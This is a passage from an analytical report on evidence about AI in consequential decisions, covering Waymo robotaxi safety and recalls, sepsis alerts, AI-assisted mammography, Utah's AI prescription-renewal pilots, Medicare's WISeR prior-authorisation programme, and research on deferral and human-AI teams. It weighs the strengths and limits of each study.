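| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Waymo shows its intervals only as graphs. The intervals in the last two rows were calculated from its published differences, which imply about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones. The calculation treats the human rate as exact. The intervals account only for chance, so they would not show whether the benchmark is unfair.

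In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. The human drivers' miles were distributed differently across the cities, which could have distorted the overall reduction of 68%, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes it only to about 67%.

The cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. Their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

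### How far to trust the comparison

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes were empty, so they had fewer people to injure than human-driven cars, which always carry a driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars from federal crash reports covering several companies. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

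This weakens the claim that driverless cars protect people better once a crash has happened. It matters less for the claim that they crash less often, since the rate of all police-reportable crashes fell too. Waymo also reports about 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and airbags in its cars inflate even when the cars are empty.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing types of crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars did the striking about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Among human-driven vehicles the two numbers must be equal, because each such crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck. This comparison can't show how often driverless cars crash, but it supports the IIHS finding without relying on Waymo's mileage. The crash descriptions are weaker evidence because the companies write them. When Jang had a language model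 read them, it recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the driverless car had done the striking.

The benchmark is also low in some respects, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Teoh and colleagues defend it as reflecting how people actually drive, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver in a new car would need a different comparison, and nobody has the mileage data to make it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crash rates per mile are comparable only when roads, places and operating conditions also match.

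Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence that its cars are less deadly. Waymo says it has not driven enough to assess deaths separately from other serious injuries.

With those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average driver on the city streets they served. Two groups using different methods reached similar results, and the gap is too large for the known biases to explain. The evidence doesn't apply to other companies' cars, or to driving in snow or on freeways.

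### One fault in every car

In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two recalls days later. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

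Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. As with other correlated errors, the company can in principle correct it in every car at once.

An earlier recall suggests that correcting a fault in self-driving software is difficult. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing in Atlanta and Austin. The company said it had installed corrected software throughout the fleet by 17 November 2025. A year later the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the incidents known to the agency had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions with children or anyone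 else, so a comparison of crash rates would not have revealed the fault.

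## Screening, prescribing and insurance approval in healthcare

Most medical AI gives a doctor a warning or an opinion, and the doctor decides what to do. In 2026 two American schemes went further. Utah began testing software that renews prescriptions, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, let private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. AI's good results against doctors on test cases don't settle whether such schemes are safe, because in a working clinic staff are busy, patients forget to mention things, and somebody has to act on the answer in time.

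### Warnings about sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems well suited to early warnings. Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 149 New York hospitals and found that each extra hour before staff completed the first set of treatments was associated with about 4% higher odds of death.

Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, offered a model that regularly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases but would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients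 to find one with sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggested a reason. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis, which are little use to a doctor who does not yet suspect it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

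Those results are from an older version of Epic's product. Epic released a new one in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. Other systems have since done better in live use. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals and found that death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported a 17% relative reduction in sepsis deaths after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER.

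Neither study randomised patients. Clinicians who confirm an alert quickly may also be quicker at everything else, and a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else the hospital changed. Still, unlike most of the systems below, a warning system that misses a case leaves the patient no worse off than before, provided that staff keep looking for sepsis themselves.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

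Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult. It uses an OpenAI model to check the electronic record while the clinician fills it in, but the clinician makes every decision. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red marks a possible danger that the clinician must look at before going on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI decision support tool during 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed 5,666 of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

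Clinicians did not use the tool well at first, and more than a third of visits ended with a red signal unresolved. After Penda coached its staff, the share fell to about 20% in the group that could see the signals. It stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software recorded the signals but did not show them to clinicians. A clinic that bought the same software but skipped the coaching might benefit much less.

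The evidence that patients recovered better is weak. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Even if that difference is real, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to detect it reliably. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, although the doctors who graded the visits were independent. Penda and the non-profit organisation PATH planned a further randomised trial to measure patient outcomes directly.

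### Reading mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. That score alone determined whether one radiologist read the examination (scores of 1 to 9) or two did (a score of 10). The software also marked suspicious areas as advice to the radiologists, who decided whom to call back.

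Lång and colleagues (2023) published an early safety analysis, Hernström and colleagues (2025) the full detection results, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) the results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
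| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers found between one screening and the next. Some grew after the examination, but radiologists missed others, so their rate is the best available measure of harmful false negatives. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a ratio of up to 1.20. The trial therefore shows that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

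Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after those two years, or never. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women will have been treated for a growth that would not have harmed them. Later screening rounds can help distinguish early detection from unnecessary treatment, because they should find fewer cancers if the extra ones were caught early.

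The MASAI trial took place in one Swedish region, with one product and mostly experienced radiologists. It is strong evidence for using AI in that setting with at least one radiologist looking at every image, but it did not test screening without a radiologist.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the resulting programme as the first state-approved one in the country that lets AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions.

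The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a procedure for renewing prescriptions with an AI program. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or old label. The program looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, recent tests and other medicines, and whether the drug still works. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the same drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

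The program must escalate a case to a doctor, a form of deferral, if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The original agreement gave the program more freedom in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
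| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the program has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The program therefore still acted only after approval. (Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every case.)

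### How often doctors agreed

In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which is the share of renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate.

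Both numbers are correct, but 91% is the one to use because a second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some.

At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second doctor would also question about 22 of those. Doctors would consider 31% of the 280 escalations, or about 87, unnecessary. If the program worked alone, the 65 patients whose renewals the first doctor questioned would receive their medicine without the extra check, and the 87 would wait for a doctor unnecessarily.

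The disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the program found potential weaknesses. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

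That comparison is reassuring but limited, because the doctors judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention her new kidney disease and the program failed to ask, the doctor reading the record would make the same mistake, which is another case of correlated error. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could be more informative if the evaluators speak to some of the patients or see their full medical records.

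A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. That would help some of the 87 patients, but it amounts to lowering the threshold for approval, so some unsafe renewals would probably be approved too. In the state's data sheet, the office welcomed the overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

### The medicines on the list

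Utah's rule for choosing which uses of AI to test comes close to the idea of a recoverable error. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo.

The agreement listed 192 medicines, and the office later removed two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, drugs that need routine laboratory tests and short courses of antibiotics. These exclusions prevent many of the worst errors. A wrongly renewed opioid can lead to a fatal overdose, and too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. Warfarin and lithium are also excluded, and both have a small margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one. A patient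 who gets three more months of an allergy pill she no longer needs usually loses a little money, and a doctor can stop the pill at her next visit.

But the list is less cautious than that description suggests. It includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. It also includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause fatal bleeding. Wrongly renewing one of these three can do permanent harm, but so can excluding them from the list or wrongly delaying a renewal, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke.

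After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed tighter rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of the three anti-clotting drugs, the program would ask about signs of bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and would refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, a sensible limit because it reduces how long an unnoticed mistake can continue. A doctor would see the patient at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and recent laboratory results would have to be on file.

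The two drugs the office has removed are flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a habit-forming sedative used in some headache pills. Doctors had reviewed the list before the launch, and both drugs had passed.

### What 250 patients can show

Suppose doctors review the first 250 patients and find no seriously harmful renewals. The true rate is then probably below 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. If the program later issued 10,000 renewals a month, up to 120 of them could be seriously harmful at that rate. If phase two also finds none, bringing the total to 1,250 patients, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 a month.

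The average also obscures the failure rate for the riskiest drugs. Five of the 192 medicines on the original list prevent clotting. If patients had asked for all the drugs equally often, only about seven of the first 250 would have been taking one of these five. Seven cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% (calculated with the full formula, because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few cases).

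The state has since dealt with part of this problem. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. But those 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. Doctronic's co-founder says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, and several renewals for one person are not independent trials.

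Reviewers would also miss failures that appear later. A doctor who reads the record on the day of the renewal can notice a missed drug interaction, but not a side effect that appears five weeks later. To count those later failures, Doctronic would have to contact patients afterwards or check hospital records.

Phase three would make rare faults harder to find. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the program issues 10,000 a month. Doctors who review a random 5% of the renewals have about a 60% chance of missing all ten dangerous ones. With a 10% sample, the chance is still about 35%. Such a review can show that the program has become worse overall, but it will rarely protect the individual patient. Doctors could protect more people with the same effort by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and very few allergy pill renewals.

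### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

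The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

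The reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since phase one kept a doctor involved, but it was weaker on the board's main point, which concerns what happens once that doctor is no longer involved. The American College of Physicians has the same worry and objects to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

The state made its best argument two weeks later, in the May memorandum, which was that untreated patients come to harm too. Research has linked failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The state also questioned how careful ordinary renewals are. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the amount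 last dispensed without asking the prescriber.

The argument is sound, but the number of deaths exaggerates what the program could achieve. Patients also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, a figure that includes cost. Even if those difficulties caused 30% of the deaths, about 37,500, faster renewals could prevent only some of them.

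The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also concedes to critics that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it or offer a free video appointment, because a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor.

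*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a critique in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A program that renews blood pressure pills without a mistake could therefore still delay the discovery of a tumour, and its error rate would not reflect that delay. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which should reduce this risk.

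Both sides make claims about how the program changes total harm to patients, which the pilot can't yet measure. After three months the office had no robust evidence of benefit, and patients don't get the full gain in speed as long as a doctor must approve each renewal. Patients who choose the service may also differ from those who don't. If the state offered the service to a random half of willing patients, it could compare missed doses and hospital visits in the two groups.

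### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah extended the experiment to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults can use an app from the company Nolla Health to get creams and other topical treatments for acne. The app assesses photographs of users' faces and their answers to set questions, and can choose only from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. It costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

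Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the program prescribes alone and doctors review its decisions daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. The first stage is a weaker test than Utah originally required for renewals, which covered 250 patients. A first prescription also leaves more to the program than a renewal does, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis.

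The lower standard is reasonable here because most of the errors are easy to undo. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can stop using it. The pilot excludes severe acne and all oral medicines, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The error most likely to do lasting harm is a wrong diagnosis, for example if the program mistakes a skin cancer for a spot and the patient treats it with cream for months. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations, but nearly all young adults with spots have nothing worse, so a high average is weak evidence of how well the system handles the rare serious cases.

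The legal position is less clear. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The same question applies to Doctronic. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

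Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for exercise plans in pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that all three could eventually work without human review.

### Approving treatment for Medicare

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme uses AI to decide what the insurer should pay for. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 15 treatments, including some steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

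The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has promised decisions on requests for insurance approval within 72 hours. Private companies check the requests with AI and other software, but a licensed clinician must review any refusal. CMS excluded emergency care and services where a substantial delay would put patients at serious risk from this process.

CMS has good reasons to check these treatments, because a refusal can spare a patient a useless operation and save public money. In a 2002 trial by Moseley and colleagues, surgery for arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a sham operation. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024.

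In both WISeR and Utah's pilot, software can help approve requests quickly, and doubtful cases go to a clinician. In Utah, the error that harms patients is usually an unsafe renewal, and from phase two onwards no doctor checks the software's approvals before they take effect. In WISeR, it is more often a wrongful denial, and a clinician must check denials before they are issued. Medicare's reviewers are therefore better placed to catch the errors that harm patients.

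How well safeguards such as a doctor's sign-off protect patients depends on how they work in practice. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Medicare's WISeR model pays the companies that review requests a share of the spending they avert, so they can earn more by refusing more. CMS adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies' work, but an adjustment has to be large to outweigh the reward for savings.

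Private Medicare plans, which have long required approval for many treatments, wrongly refuse enough requests to matter. In a sample of refusals from 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. According to the research organisation KFF, patients or doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. As with social media appeals, these cases are not typical of all refusals, but many people with a good case probably never appealed.

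### When waiting is the harm

A careful review of refusals does nothing for patients whose requests the insurer approves. They wait too, and in most systems they are the majority. Suppose 1,000 doctors' requests include 900 for justified treatment. Software approves 800 of these in three days. It flags the other 100, and reviewers correct 90 of those mistakes, but their decisions take ten days. Only ten patients are wrongly refused, which looks like an excellent result. Yet the other 890 have together waited

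800 × 3 + 90 × 10 = 3,300 days.

If a wrongful refusal does as much harm as 100 days of waiting, the ten refusals are equivalent to 1,000 days, compared with 3,300 days of actual waiting. Cutting the ordinary wait from three days to one and a half would save 1,200 days, more than eliminating every wrongful refusal would. But if patients can easily wait a week, a day's delay may do only a tenth as much harm. The waiting then counts as 330 days, and the refusals do more harm.

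Human review of refusals is a good safeguard only where waiting does the patient little harm. CMS has tried to limit WISeR to such cases by excluding urgent services, but delaying some of the 15 treatments can still cause harm. A wound can become infected while a company considers a request, and a later approval does not undo two weeks of severe back pain. An appeal takes longer still, so for these patients the error may be found too late to prevent the harm.

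Evidence from other treatments links delay to serious harm. Hanna and colleagues (2020) combined studies of several common cancers and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. Those studies were observational, and WISeR doesn't cover cancer surgery, so the figure can't be applied to it. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 29% of doctors said that an insurer's approval process had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The association campaigns against such processes, and the doctors' reports were not checked, but they suggest that the harm from delay goes beyond inconvenience.

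The promised 72 hours also covers only part of the wait. Staff first have to collect the records and fill in the request. If the company rejects it because a document is missing, staff can resubmit it, and the company gets another 72 hours. A programme could therefore meet its target every time while patients waited for weeks. CMS could check for this by publishing the time from a doctor's order to the treatment, for both approved and refused requests, and comparing it with the time in states without WISeR.

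Automatically approving a request when the company misses its deadline can shorten the wait more reliably than adding a reviewer, because the company would bear the consequences of its own delay. Medicare would pay for some unnecessary treatments, and the rule would be a mistake for a harmful operation. It is better suited to a wound dressing or an injection that a doctor has already judged necessary, because the patient can't get back the time lost to a delay, and Medicare could recover the money later.

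## What a human reviewer adds

Hospitals, insurers and employers often reassure people by promising that a person will check what the software proposes. These checks cost money and cause delay, and a reviewer can replace a right answer with a wrong one. An organisation therefore needs to know which cases are worth sending to a person, and whether its reviewers reduce the number of errors.

### Which cases to send to a person

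In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed the simplest form of deferral, in which a program either answers a case or rejects it, and every rejection carries the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, as summarised in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). With c = 0.1, it answers when it is at least 90% confident.

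Chow's rule doesn't take into account what happens to the rejected cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the program also learns from past decisions by the kind of person who will receive the case. The paper's example is a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide them itself. It should also defer less often on patients from a group the doctor is biased against.

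Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the program should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. A more general rule includes costs. Let p be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, q the probability that the answer is still wrong after review, h the harm from a wrong answer and c the cost of a review. The expected loss is p × h without review and q × h + c with it, so review pays when

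(p − q) × h > c.

If a review costs €50 and a wrong decision does €10,000 of harm, the reviewer only has to lower the error rate by half a percentage point to cover the review's cost. If the harm is only €20, the review costs more than it saves even when it prevents an error that was certain to happen.

Choosing cases for human review by the program's confidence alone can select the wrong ones. For example, two insurance claims might each have €10,000 at stake and cost €50 to review. The program has a 30% chance of being wrong about the first, but the file contains so little information that a reviewer would do no better. It has a 2% chance of being wrong about the second, and a reviewer would halve that. Reviewing the first claim would waste the €50, while reviewing the second would reduce expected harm by €100.

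Mozannar and Sontag also showed why engineers should train the program to complement its reviewer. Suppose 60% of scans are type A and 40% are type B, and a doctor reads 98% of type A correctly but only 70% of type B. A simple model trained on all the scans gets 80% of each type right. If it passes type A to the doctor and keeps type B, the two together are right 90.8% of the time. A model trained to concentrate on type B might get 95% of those right, which would raise the total to 96.8%, although it would score worse than the simple model if tested alone on all the scans.

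According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), later researchers have extended the method to several experts, so a program could choose between a nurse and a specialist, for example. But Madras and colleagues simulated their decision makers, and many of Mozannar and Sontag's experts were also artificial. A real organisation would need records of its reviewers' decisions together with the true outcomes, and few organisations have such records.

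In these models, the person who receives a deferred case decides it alone. But in most workplaces, the reviewer sees the program's answer and approves or changes it, so q depends on how that answer influences her.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

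The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). The combination did better at creating content, such as text or images (g = 0.19), though the interval, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a machine's proposal is a decision, so the result for decisions applies to reviewers.

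It also mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team used the same kind of AI assistance for several tasks, with these results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
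| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, human involvement cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so a €50 review would pay for itself if an error cost more than about €294. In the hotel review task, human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so adding a human reviewer would do harm even if it were free. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are less accurate than the AI are also bad at judging when to trust it.

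The experiments varied widely, and their AI systems are now old. As models improve, AI alone will probably outperform people alone on more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person made results worse. However, in over 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

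Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical one was a single session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies behind Vaccaro's analysis included outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues analysed the same results again, separating the conditions with feedback from those without:

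| Condition | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense, because a person can learn which explanations to believe only by finding out when the AI was wrong. But both intervals for feedback include zero, and the last row is based on 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. If they are right, reviewers who find out what happened, as with bad debts or factory parts, could become much better than the people in these experiments, while reviewers who never find out would stay about as bad as those people were.

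### Doctors with an AI assistant

Several trials have compared doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports a second trial, in which 92 doctors answered questions about what to do next for a patient, such as how to follow up a spot on the lung.

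*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult published cases and a Google model called AMIE, and counted how often a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had 70 doctors work with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its opinion with theirs. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on kidney disease with and without suggestions from GPT-5, the newest model in these studies. It counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first three.

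| Trial | AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, next steps | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

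The AI usually helped the doctors, but doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any trial. The gap between doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be chance in the second and fourth rows. (Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone, one in the abstract and one in the results.) The two-point gain from using GPT-4 in the first row could also be chance. The doctors in the second row spent about two minutes longer on each case when they used GPT-4, and longer answers may have scored better because the graders took no points off for wrong answers.

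In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group first answered on their own, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. When the first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, doctors corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. So these doctors were hardly ever misled, but they rejected or overlooked about half of the good advice they needed.

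These doctors raised GPT-5's error rate from 22.9% to 42.5% if we count them as its reviewers, which is somewhat unfair to them. Nobody asked them to start from the model's answer and change it only for a good reason, as a reviewer of prescriptions or insurance claims does. They also worked from tidy case summaries and couldn't see the patient, so they had no information the model lacked. Goh and colleagues accordingly warn against concluding that AI should diagnose without a doctor's oversight.

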